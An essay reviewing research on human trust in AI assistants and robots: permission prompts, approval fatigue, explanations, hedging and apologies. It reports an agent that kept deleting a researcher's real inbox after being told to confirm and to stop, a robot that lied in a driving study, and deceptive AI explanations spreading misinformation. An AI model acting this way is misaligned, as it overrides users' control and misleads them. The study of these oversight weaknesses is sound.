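The setup should have encouraged caution, because participants had answered questions about their concern for privacy beforehand and every decision came with a warning that the assistant might request data it didn't need. Even so, 97% agreed at least once to share unnecessary data. But the assistant was imaginary, so it couldn't leak a real passport number, and some people may have seen no harm in sharing something like the name of an online workspace. Participants were more careful with sensitive data, and withheld Social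 Security numbers in 46% of cases where the task required them.

An assistant's mistakes made people more guarded. When its requests included unnecessary data, 26% of people never chose "always share", compared with 17% when they didn't, and 79% chose "never share" at least once, compared with 68%. Only a quarter of the tasks contained these mistakes, so people had fewer chances to choose either option in them. That may explain part of the first change but not the second, because fewer chances would have made "never share" less common.

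### Approval fatigue

An 18-action simulation is too short to show what happens when prompts keep coming for hours. Coding agents provide more evidence because they may ask a programmer to approve dozens or hundreds of commands a day. Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

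A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. As Anthropic acknowledges, most of the prompts probably do concern safe, routine commands.

Anthropic tested how often people catch a dangerous permission request in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

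Combining the testers' 86.4% approval rate for dangerous commands with the 97% approval rate among ordinary users gives a d′ of about 0.8, less than half the figure for people who approved every action of Yan's assistant. The comparison is rough because the two rates come from different people, but the difference is large.

A figure as low as 13.6% could mean that testers examined few of the commands but recognised most of the dangers they saw, or that they examined every command and didn't recognise most of the dangers. The drop during a session suggests that they paid less attention as they went on, since people don't forget what a dangerous command looks like after 50 prompts. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly, so some of the drop may reflect differences between people rather than fatigue.

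Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to emphasise how badly people do. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and a programmer whose own files were at risk might look harder. However, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which would tend to make people more careful. Even if people stopped three times as many dangerous commands as the 13.6% stopped here, they would still miss most of them.

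Outside the experiment, many people have turned off some or all permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either run Claude Code with its permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Resilient Cyber and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describe another Anthropic analysis, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

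Experienced users might turn off the prompts because they are tired of them, or because the agent has earned their trust over hundreds of sessions. If the agent rarely makes mistakes and the user can undo them, turning off the prompts could be sensible. We can't tell from the logs alone which of these users trust the agent too much.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more about such decisions. How closely people examined an agent's work depended on how much they trusted the agent, how important the task was, how much time they had and what could go wrong. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

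That warning matters for assistants that learn to answer permission prompts on the user's behalf. Wu and colleagues built a model that predicted people's data-sharing decisions with 85% accuracy. But those people often shared too much, so a model that imitates them well will also share too much. If a tired user approves everything late in the day, the assistant may learn that the user wants it to stop asking.

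### Do people trust a system more because it asks?

People dislike it when an agent takes an important step without asking. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. They gave it five tasks: find a payment deadline, write and send an email to a professor, compare internship offers, plan a schedule, and identify the right version of an assignment to submit.

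The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students named this as the riskiest part of the task, and 18 wanted a preview, although most thought the email was adequate or good. Students also rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. On a five-point scale, the average was 4.65 for the email and no more than 2.85 for any other task. Trust averaged 3.10 for the email and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other tasks.

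Students had little wish for the agent to ask permission when choosing which version of an assignment to use (2.40), even though the wrong choice could have hurt their grade. The agent only identified the file, and they could check it before submitting anything. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people want to be asked when they can't undo an action and other people will see the result. One student admitted telling the agent to send an email once it was written. The agent presumed consent on what looked like good evidence, but the student still thought it should have waited for someone to review the draft.

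Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, meaning regret that the agent acted without authorisation even though it did the job well. But the email also had the lowest success rating, 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the other tasks. Some students may have trusted the agent less partly because they thought its email could have been better.

These results show that people want permission requests, but they don't show that the requests increase trust in a system. Every student used an agent that sent the email without asking, so there was no comparison group that received a request. The closest evidence comes from the table-setting robots, which received higher trust ratings when they followed the rule "don't impose". Procedural justice research also suggests that consulting people makes them more willing to accept a decision. All three designs in Yan's experiment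 asked permission for at least some actions, so the experiment can't show how trust or approval would change without any requests.

A direct test would have an assistant propose the same right and wrong actions to two randomly assigned groups. One group would have to approve each action before it went ahead. The other would see the same description at the same moment, but the action would go ahead unless they stopped it. If the first group stopped fewer wrong actions and trusted the assistant more than the second group did, the request would be creating overtrust. If the first group stopped fewer wrong actions but both groups trusted the assistant equally, the request would just be making it easy to say yes.

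Refusing a permission request should be easier than turning down the evacuation robot that asked "would you like to follow me?", so the high approval rates for unwanted actions are more striking.

### Which requests help people catch mistakes?

The table compares permission requests by how many wrong or unrequested actions people stopped. Only results from the same study are directly comparable, because the tasks and actions differed so much between studies.

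| Study | Kind of request | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Yan | Approval of every action | 60% |
| Yan | Automated review first | 54% |
| Yan | User's own rules | 40% |
| Anthropic | Command prompt early in a session | About 17% |
| Anthropic | Command prompt after 50 or more prompts | About 5% |
| Wu and colleagues | Request for unneeded data that the user knew was unneeded | 62% |
| Wu and colleagues | Request for unneeded data that the user thought was needed | 22% |

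People stopped far more of the unwanted actions in Yan's experiment than in Anthropic's. Yan's prompts described each action in ordinary language, including the recipient, the data or the amount of money, whereas Anthropic's testers had to recognise a dangerous computer command. This could explain part of the difference, and so could the number of unwanted actions. Seven of Yan's 18 actions went beyond the request, so participants would soon have learned to be suspicious, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many harmless ones. Anthropic's experiment is closer to real life in this respect, since few people would keep using an assistant that overreached more than a third of the time.

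Cutting the number of prompts should reduce fatigue, but it isn't enough by itself. When Yan's automated review reduced the prompts from 18 to 10, people approved slightly more of the extra actions, though the difference could easily be chance. Perhaps 18 prompts in a few minutes were too few to tire anyone. People may also have assumed that the review had removed the worst actions, although it had passed all seven on to them.

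Asking about a whole plan may work better than asking about each step. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve, which users can compare with what they want more easily than they can a single command. But users may reject a plan just because they want a different approach, so the 39% figure doesn't show that they catch the plans that contain mistakes.

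An agent can still go wrong after a person approves its plan. Salerno and colleagues describe a study of 48 people who preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during a task instead of only at the end. They also suggest that a prompt should let people specify whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. Otherwise, an agent that isn't allowed to delete a folder one way may propose another way.

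In the cockpit study, pilots overlooked actions they hadn't thought to expect. In the data-sharing study, people refused to share unnecessary data much more often when they had already worked out what the task required. An assistant could help users form expectations by asking "Which of these files do you still need?" before it shows the list it intends to delete. Users could then compare the list with their own answer. Neither study tested such a question, and answering one would take too much effort for routine actions, but it might be worthwhile before an irreversible action.

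A firm rule protects people better than a prompt when they already know that they never want something, because it doesn't require them to stay attentive through many requests. But broad rules can block useful actions. In Yan's experiment, the "never" rules stopped 11 actions that the tasks required. Yan suggests building narrower rules from people's decisions, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient while still asking about new ones. The user would have to confirm each new rule, which gives some protection against rules learned from approvals the user gave when tired.

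The software also has to enforce the veto. Yan describes an AI safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and kept going when she told it to stop. Her instruction was just more text for the agent to interpret. Yan's prototype puts a separate program between the agent and its tools, so a blocked action stays blocked even if the agent misunderstands or ignores an instruction. But the program isn't reliable enough yet. In a test of simulated "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

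For actions that people can reverse, Yan proposes a short countdown in which the user can cancel, or an undo button afterwards. Both would reduce the number of prompts and leave people more attention for the prompts that matter. Neither would have helped the students whose agent emailed a professor before they had any reason to stop it, which is why 15 of the 20 wanted better previews of what the agent was about to do.

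## Do explanations and admissions of doubt inform people or only persuade them?

Besides asking permission, many systems give a reason for what they propose, and some warn that they may be wrong. An explanation informs people if it helps them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. If people accept more of both, it has only persuaded them. An admission of doubt should make people reject more wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones.

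Where acceptance of right answers rises a lot and acceptance of wrong ones rises a little, d′ can show which has happened.

### The photocopier experiment

The belief that people will agree to a request if given any reason, even an empty one, comes largely from one experiment. For *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had an experimenter approach 120 people in a New York university library just before they paid for their photocopies. The experimenter asked to go first to copy either 5 or 20 pages. Some people heard only "May I use the xerox machine?" Others also heard an empty, or placebic, reason ("because I have to make copies"), and the rest heard a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the person at the machine, and large if the experimenter had more.

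| Request | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Empty reason | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Real reason | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people were following a script of agreeing when a favour came with a reason, without considering what the reason was. When the favour was large, the empty reason made no difference, which suggests that people start to consider the reason when agreeing would inconvenience them.

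The famous result depends on a difference of five people, 9 versus 14 out of 15. That is a 33-point gap, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 61 points. A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), adds that the data barely support the contrast between small and large favours, because the difference between the two effects has a standard error of 19 points. When both sizes of favour are combined, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with the empty one and 62.5% with the real one. Popular accounts that treat "because" as a magic word usually leave out the large favours.

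Later experiments gave mixed results. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), the psychologist Valerie Folkes found that people agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. Two of Folkes's studies, with 42 and 96 people, also did not reproduce the original result. Langer and colleagues replied that "People are sometimes mindful and sometimes not", which is a much weaker claim than the one that made the experiment famous.

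Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, knew of only one published direct replication. In that study, empty and real reasons both raised compliance by nearly 0.7 standard deviations, although the researchers excluded 34 of their 163 participants. Looser replications found effects between about 0.15 and 0.43.

Heino and colleagues then ran their own trial, in which 280 Finnish vocational students received daily text messages reminding them to wear an activity monitor. Half the students got messages that opened with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". They wore the monitor for a median of 4,808 minutes over the week, compared with 4,909 for students whose messages gave no reason. The trial makes an effect larger than about 0.3 standard deviations unlikely. But the students had already agreed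 to wear the monitor, and some may not have read the messages.

Even if the original effect is real, it is about doing a favour, like giving way to a delivery robot, so the experiment can't show that empty reasons make people believe bad advice.

### Empty reasons from software

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the idea to an app that recommends meals. Thirty people with a background in information technology used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

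Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". Ten others saw real explanations, which described what the app calculated and how certain it was. Two of the people who saw no explanations agreed with the statement "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", compared with nine who saw placebic explanations and all ten who saw real ones.

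Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did. With groups of ten, that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.09 on Fisher's exact test). The placebic explanation for the meal also had some content, because it told people they would "reach the best result with the recommendation". All four people who chose the salad after getting this explanation said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that claim rather than to the word "because". In the evacuation simulation by Nayyar and colleagues, a truly empty reason had no detectable effect.

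Other experiments found that poor explanations failed to increase trust or even reduced it. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest. An AI offered predictions, with or without "bogus" explanations that sounded plausible but didn't reflect how it had reached them. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations, and people tended to go with their own intuition. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), an explanation lowered trust in a classifier that was right 97% of the time and made no difference to trust in one that was right 3% of the time. People seem to have judged the second classifier by its record, as the competence view predicts.

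### When checking is cheap

Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people agree more often with an AI whether it was right or wrong, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). Researchers had hoped that explanations would expose the AI's mistakes. Also in 2021, Buçinca and colleagues proposed a remedy in *To Trust or to Think* called "cognitive forcing", which makes people stop and think before they accept the AI's answer.

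Vasconcelos and colleagues made a more hopeful case in 2023, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. On their account, people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, so an explanation can reduce over-reliance if it makes checking easy enough. A simple version of the argument is that a check is worth making when

(1 − r) × q × L > C

where r is how often the user believes the system is right, q is the chance that a check exposes a mistake, L is the loss from accepting a mistake, and C is the cost of the check.

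Suppose a user believes an assistant is right 80% of the time, a check catches 80% of mistakes, and each accepted mistake wastes 30 minutes. The user would then expect a check to save an average of 0.2 × 0.8 × 30 = 4.8 minutes, and wouldn't bother if checking took ten. An explanation that points to the one figure worth looking up might cut the checking time to two minutes, and the user would then check. But if the explanation is also so fluent that the user now believes the assistant is right 95% of the time, the expected saving falls to 1.2 minutes, and the user would skip even a two-minute check.

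The same explanation can therefore make an answer easier to check and make checking seem less necessary. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the task, since a proposed route through a maze is much easier to verify than a medical diagnosis.

### Sources and contradictions

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult questions, all with two possible answers, with help from an imaginary model called Theta that was right half the time. Theta's responses contained an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

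| Theta's response | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Discrimination, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 0.10 |

A negative d′ means people followed wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones.

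Explanations mostly persuaded people. Averaged over responses with and without sources, they raised agreement with right answers from 70% to 79% and with wrong answers from 73% to 80%, so d′, a measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones, was almost unchanged. When people saw an explanation, they were also more confident in their final answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

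Even so, if people responded the same way to other assistants, such explanations would raise their overall accuracy whenever the assistant was right more than about 43% of the time, provided both kinds of mistake did equal harm. Most assistants that people choose to use are probably more accurate than that on most questions.

Sources did better, raising agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10 when there was no explanation. Yet 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw sources but didn't open any. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Even they gave the wrong answer most of the time, although the sources were generally accurate.

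Some participants said that an answer seemed more credible simply because it had sources. This was harmless here because every source was real and relevant. But a model that attached invented or irrelevant links could seem just as credible to anyone who didn't open them.

Contradictions also helped people catch mistakes. When asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, Theta wrongly answered yes, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Anyone who compared the two numbers could see the answer was wrong. People followed 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations and 73% of those with no explanation.

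Only three questions produced contradictions, though, and Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so people might have been more sceptical of those three wrong answers anyway. This protection may also weaken as models improve, because more consistent explanations will contain fewer clues that an answer is wrong.

### Showing the model's reasoning

Some models generate a long "reasoning trace" before they answer, and many products show users the trace or a summary of it. Palod and colleagues warn that a trace may not reflect the model's internal computation, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer.

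One experiment tested whether traces help by giving people with a high-school education physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants knew enough to follow an argument but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

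| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 0.16 |
| Case for the answer | 74% | 58% | 0.44 |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 0.39 |
| Full trace | 75% | 54% | 0.57 |
| Case for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing the full trace raised people's acceptance of right answers by 15 points and didn't change their acceptance of wrong ones. They could tell the two apart about as well as people who saw the case for and against an answer. This doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them, and that only the case for and against improved their judgement. The one-sided case comes closest to pure persuasion, since it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

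Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. Neither the 7-point benefit of showing both sides nor the 4-point harm of showing one side is distinguishable from zero.

People were poor judges of which explanations helped them. They rated the one-sided case helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other kind, although people who saw it accepted the most wrong answers. When people found a full trace helpful, they accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. A confusing trace may sometimes be a sign that the answer is wrong, so making every trace easier to follow could remove a useful warning.

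Longer explanations don't necessarily persuade people more than brief ones. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people agreed with an AI's recommendation 88.7% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 90.0% with brief reasoning and 90.7% with extensive reasoning. In a second phase, they also had relevant information about personality fit, which they knew the AI lacked. Agreement then fell to 77.3% without reasoning, but only to 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning.

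The second phase's result is more worrying because people had a specific reason to overrule the AI, and they did so less often after reading its reasoning. The effect is small, about four points. The rates also measure overall agreement, so they don't separate right recommendations from wrong ones.

Explanations can also lower people's trust in a system that deserves it. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations of the actions of software agents that represent their own beliefs, desires and intentions. A full explanation lowered trust compared with no explanation, perhaps because it was too long or complex. A contrastive explanation, which covers only why the agent chose one action over a particular alternative, produced more trust than the full one.

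*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in chains of reasoning and asked people to find them. People who agreed with the model's conclusion and trusted it more were less likely to notice the error. They may have read less critically because they already agreed, or they may have trusted the model because they missed the error. The correlation fits both explanations, and in either case people can read a faulty argument and still trust the model.

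### Saying "I'm not sure, but"

Hedging is the polite behavior most likely to reduce misplaced trust. It gives people information about the system's competence if the system hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong.

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues studied how people respond when a language model expresses uncertainty in its answers to medical questions. People relied less on wrong answers and gave more accurate answers themselves, particularly when the model used the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but". This is good evidence that polite wording can protect people from over-reliance, at least when the hedges appear in suitable places.

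How much hedges inform users depends on which answers carry them. A hypothetical assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and hedges on 30. Users can't check any of the answers, so they accept 90% of the plain ones and half of the hedged ones. If 15 of the 20 wrong answers carry a hedge, users accept 82.5% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, a d′ of 0.68. If the assistant places the hedges at random, with the same wording, number of hedges and user caution, users accept 78% of both right and wrong answers, and d′ is zero. Random hedges make users reject more answers without helping them tell right from wrong.

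*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically failed to express their uncertainty, which leaves people likely to rely on wrong answers. Palod and colleagues describe work by Xiong and colleagues, also from 2024, in which models that stated their confidence in words were often overconfident, particularly on questions that require specialised knowledge. Users are least able to notice mistakes on those questions. In a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, people who read models' default explanations overestimated how accurate the models were.

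These results come from older models, and newer models' stated doubt may match their error rates better. Even when confidence and error rates match well, people don't necessarily make better decisions. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but didn't make their decisions more accurate. With a well-calibrated score of 70%, people know that about 30% of such answers are wrong, but not which ones.

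How a system displays its doubt also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty cues attached to individual words, to the relations between parts of an answer, and to the answer as a whole. The word-level cues made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect errors. This may be because marking a few words as doubtful makes the unmarked ones look reliable.

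Cues about relations had a different drawback. People who saw them clicked on fewer links, did fewer web searches and reported relying more on the AI, although they didn't agree with it more often. They seem to have used the AI's account of its own uncertainty as a substitute for checking. Both these cues and the cues about the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. This could be useful if it led people to check more, but those who saw cues about relations checked less.

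### When a reason is worth giving

An explanation helps people only if it is true, and fluent wording doesn't show whether it is. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) reported that deceptive systems that gave explanations could be more convincing than honest ones and could strengthen belief in misinformation.

A language model's explanation can be factually accurate and still mislead people about how the model reached its answer. For example, "Brazil has about 213 million people" may be true but have played no part in producing the answer. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and nine of them took its explanations as at least roughly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Users have no practical way to check such an account, even though they can look up Brazil's population. A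 system that gives supporting facts should present them as evidence for the answer, not as a record of its reasoning.

The reason also has to be relevant to the decision. Knowing that an algorithm calculated a meal recommendation doesn't help anyone decide whether a mother who hates salad will stick to her diet. A useful explanation would include an estimate of how much faster she would lose weight with the salad than with the next best lunch. In Eiband and colleagues' experiment, five of the ten people who saw real explanations rejected the salad because its advantage over the alternatives seemed too small. They knew that the app was highly certain, but the size of the advantage mattered more. Contrastive explanations are meant to supply this kind of comparison, but they can fail to help if the user never considered the alternative used for comparison.

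Finally, checking the reason must be worth the user's effort. A user can compare two population figures in the same paragraph in a few seconds, but following a link takes longer, and most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened one. A system could quote the relevant sentence from a source beside the claim it supports so that the user doesn't have to open the link, though the user would then depend on the system to quote it accurately.

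## Do apologies restore trust the system has not earned?

Trust repair is anything a system says or does after an error to win trust back. The user notices a mistake and trusts the system less, the system responds, and trust then recovers wholly, partly or not at all. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI*, sort the usual responses into apologies, denials, explanations and promises. (The "I'm sorry" in the Clemson experiments was something else, because it followed the student's mistakes and not the aid's.)

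None of these responses makes the system err less often, so users are wrong to trust it as much as before unless they had overreacted to the error.

The system's record shows whether the user overreacted. A simple rule, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance that the next answer will be right as

(right answers + 1) / (all answers + 2)

Suppose an assistant gives 19 right answers and then a wrong one. The rule estimates its competence at 20/22, or about 91%. If the mistake annoys the user so much that they expect only 60% of its answers to be right, an apology that raises this to 90% corrects an overreaction. Now suppose another assistant has given 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so the rule estimates its competence at 13/22, or about 59%. A user who expects 60% is already well calibrated, and an apology that raises this to 90% creates overtrust.

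### Promises and apologies between people

In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) measured trust repair with real money. Their 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of a game with a partner they never met. In each round the participant could keep $6 or pass it to the partner. Passed money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The researchers had decided in advance that the partner would return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one. Participants learned what the partner had chosen even when they kept their money.

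Before the third round, some people received a handwritten promise to return $9 every time. Others received an apology ("I really screwed up"), both messages or neither. The table shows how much each message alone changed the share of people who passed their money, compared with no message. The figures are percentage points from the researchers' statistical model.

| Message | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Long run |
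|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
| Apology | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 | +2 |

The promise made trust recover faster, but not to a higher level. People who received no message also learned to trust the partner, by watching the partner return $9 round after round. Believing the promise was the right choice here because the partner kept it. If the partner had continued to return nothing, the promise would have cost the people who read it an average of about $3.50 in the third round alone (0.58 × $6).

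None of the apology's effects in the table is statistically significant, but the comparison may understate them. The researchers tested the apology-only groups at a different time from the others. Among people who had not been lied to, the apology group was about 10 points less willing to pass in the second round, before anyone had apologised. Schweitzer and colleagues also point out that most earlier studies had asked people to judge an imaginary offender. An apology may improve someone's opinion of the offender without making them willing to risk money.

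Half the participants had also been lied to before the first two rounds, for example with an offer to return $12. Among people who got no later message, the lies lowered long-run passing by 37 points, even though the partner behaved well from the third round on. After the lies, a promise raised third-round passing by only 7 points, instead of 58.

Whether an apology works may depend on what went wrong. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), 200 students watched a job interview with an accountant whose former employer said she had filed an incorrect tax return. Some students heard that she hadn't known the rules, and others that she had done it on purpose. She either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied responsibility. Apologising generally worked better than denial when she was accused of ignorance, but worse when she was accused of dishonesty.

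Kim and colleagues explain this by what people infer from a single act. An incompetent player can't hit a home run, so one success is good evidence of skill, and observers discount one failure because skilled people sometimes fail. Observers judge someone dishonest after one theft, but a single honest act proves little because thieves also behave honestly when someone is watching. Admitting incompetence therefore damages trust less than admitting dishonesty. The pattern appeared in ratings of the accountant's integrity and in students' willingness to hire her and give her responsibility, but not in ratings of her competence.

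Most machine errors are failures of competence, so this research predicts that apologies should help. But the reason for discounting a single failure applies less well to machines. A tired accountant can do better after a night's sleep, while a navigation program that misreads a junction today will probably misread it tomorrow unless someone changes the program or the map.

### Robots that apologise

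Experiments on whether robots' apologies repair trust have had mixed results. In an early tally of seven, three found that apologies repaired trust, three found that they didn't, and one found that they damaged it. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) notes that Esterwood and Robert's review found no consistent pattern across repair strategies and little theory to explain why.

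Esterwood and Robert later pooled 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared robots' attempts to repair trust with no attempt. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports that apologies and explanations worked best but the overall effect was small. Esterwood considers it too small to matter in practice. Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small. An effect of that size would mean that the average person who received a repair attempt trusted the robot more than about 58% of those who didn't.

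This is good news for anyone worried about overtrust, though disappointing for designers who want forgiving users. It suggests that an apology doesn't usually make people forget the error. Apologies may still have larger effects than the average in particular situations, such as the evacuation simulation, where they worked when the robot gave them as people were making their choice.

Repeated errors make trust even harder to restore. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had 240 people work with a robot that made three mistakes and responded to each with the same strategy, which was an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. No strategy had fully restored trust by the end, the University of Michigan reports. Denials did worst, and the other three did about equally well. People who stop believing a robot by its third apology are being sensible, because the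 first two didn't stop the errors.

Esterwood also sees the opposite danger, that people may never find out a robot has learned from its mistakes (World Economic Forum, 2023). Participants in the money game could see that their partner had reformed even while keeping their own money. Someone who stops using a robot gets no such evidence, so their trust can stay too low long after the robot has improved. An apology could persuade them to try it again, preferably on a task where another mistake would do little harm.

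A promise is riskier than an apology because the user can see whether the robot keeps it. According to the literature review in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), trust falls more sharply after a robot breaks a promise than after simpler repairs.

Some people seem to separate a robot's manners from its ability. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured people's trust at the start, after a success, after a planned failure, after an apology and after a short time to reflect. The apology only partly repaired trust. It improved people's feelings about the robot's communication more than their belief in its competence, and even two errors made them less willing to give it work again. A well-calibrated user would respond much as they did, since an apology shows that a robot communicates well but not that it has become more reliable.

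Deception raises a further problem because even a competent robot can lie. Kantwon Rogers and Reiden Webber of Georgia Tech studied apologies after a robot lied in a driving simulation with 341 online participants, according to Rocking Robots. An apology that admits the lie gives the driver reason to question the robot's next claim, but a bare "I'm sorry" hides the lie, so the driver could assume a sensor failed and trust the robot again.

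### Feeling better and relying again

What people report after a repair doesn't always match what they do. Even in the money game, where ratings and choices usually agreed closely, the promise affected opinions for longer than it affected choices. Among people who had not been lied to, those who had received only a promise rated their partner's trustworthiness at an average of 4.77 out of 7 at the end, compared with 3.48 among those who had received no message. By then, the two groups were almost equally willing to pass their money.

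People's ratings of robots and their behaviour towards them can point in opposite directions. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), people's choices in a game showed more trust in a robot with a modern synthetic voice than in one with the default voice, but their questionnaires showed the reverse. Justifying a mistake, promising to do better and denying the mistake all helped to repair trust. *The Robot That Showed Remorse* describes a small study in which the robot NAO misheard people and then apologised with a display of remorse, apologised without one, or didn't apologise. The type of apology had no significant effect on people's beliefs about NAO and a barely significant effect on their behaviour towards it.

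Two experiments on AI advice measured reliance directly. OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a company's summary of the research, describes how people estimated weights or rated attractiveness with advice from an AI or a human expert. The adviser was accurate at first, made a large error, and then gave no apology, a simple apology or one that explained the cause. The researchers measured reliance as the weight of advice:

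(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it completely. If someone first guesses 60 kilograms, hears 80 and settles on 76, the weight is 0.8. When the adviser erred and apologised, the weight fell by an average of 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human. In the example, a fall of 0.45 would lower the final guess from 76 to 67 kilograms.

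A simple apology from the AI didn't significantly repair reliance or confidence, and may have done harm. In the weight task, reliance recovered more when the AI blamed an outside cause, for example that "information fed into AI did not include similar images", than when it blamed its own limitations. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which blaming external factors was also most effective.

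In other experiments, cited in *WSM-Aware HRI*, robots that accepted blame did better than robots that denied it. The agent's appearance may explain part of the disagreement. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Kim and Song in which humanlike agents regained more trust by accepting blame, while machine-like agents regained more by blaming their surroundings.

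If the AI's excuse about missing images is true, it will probably fail again on the next unusual image, because nobody has supplied the missing data. A careful user would keep taking its advice on ordinary images and distrust it on unusual ones. That would be better calibrated than distrusting all its advice, and the AI's earlier accuracy gives some support for relying on it again. But an overall rise in reliance doesn't show whether people drew this distinction or just accepted the excuse.

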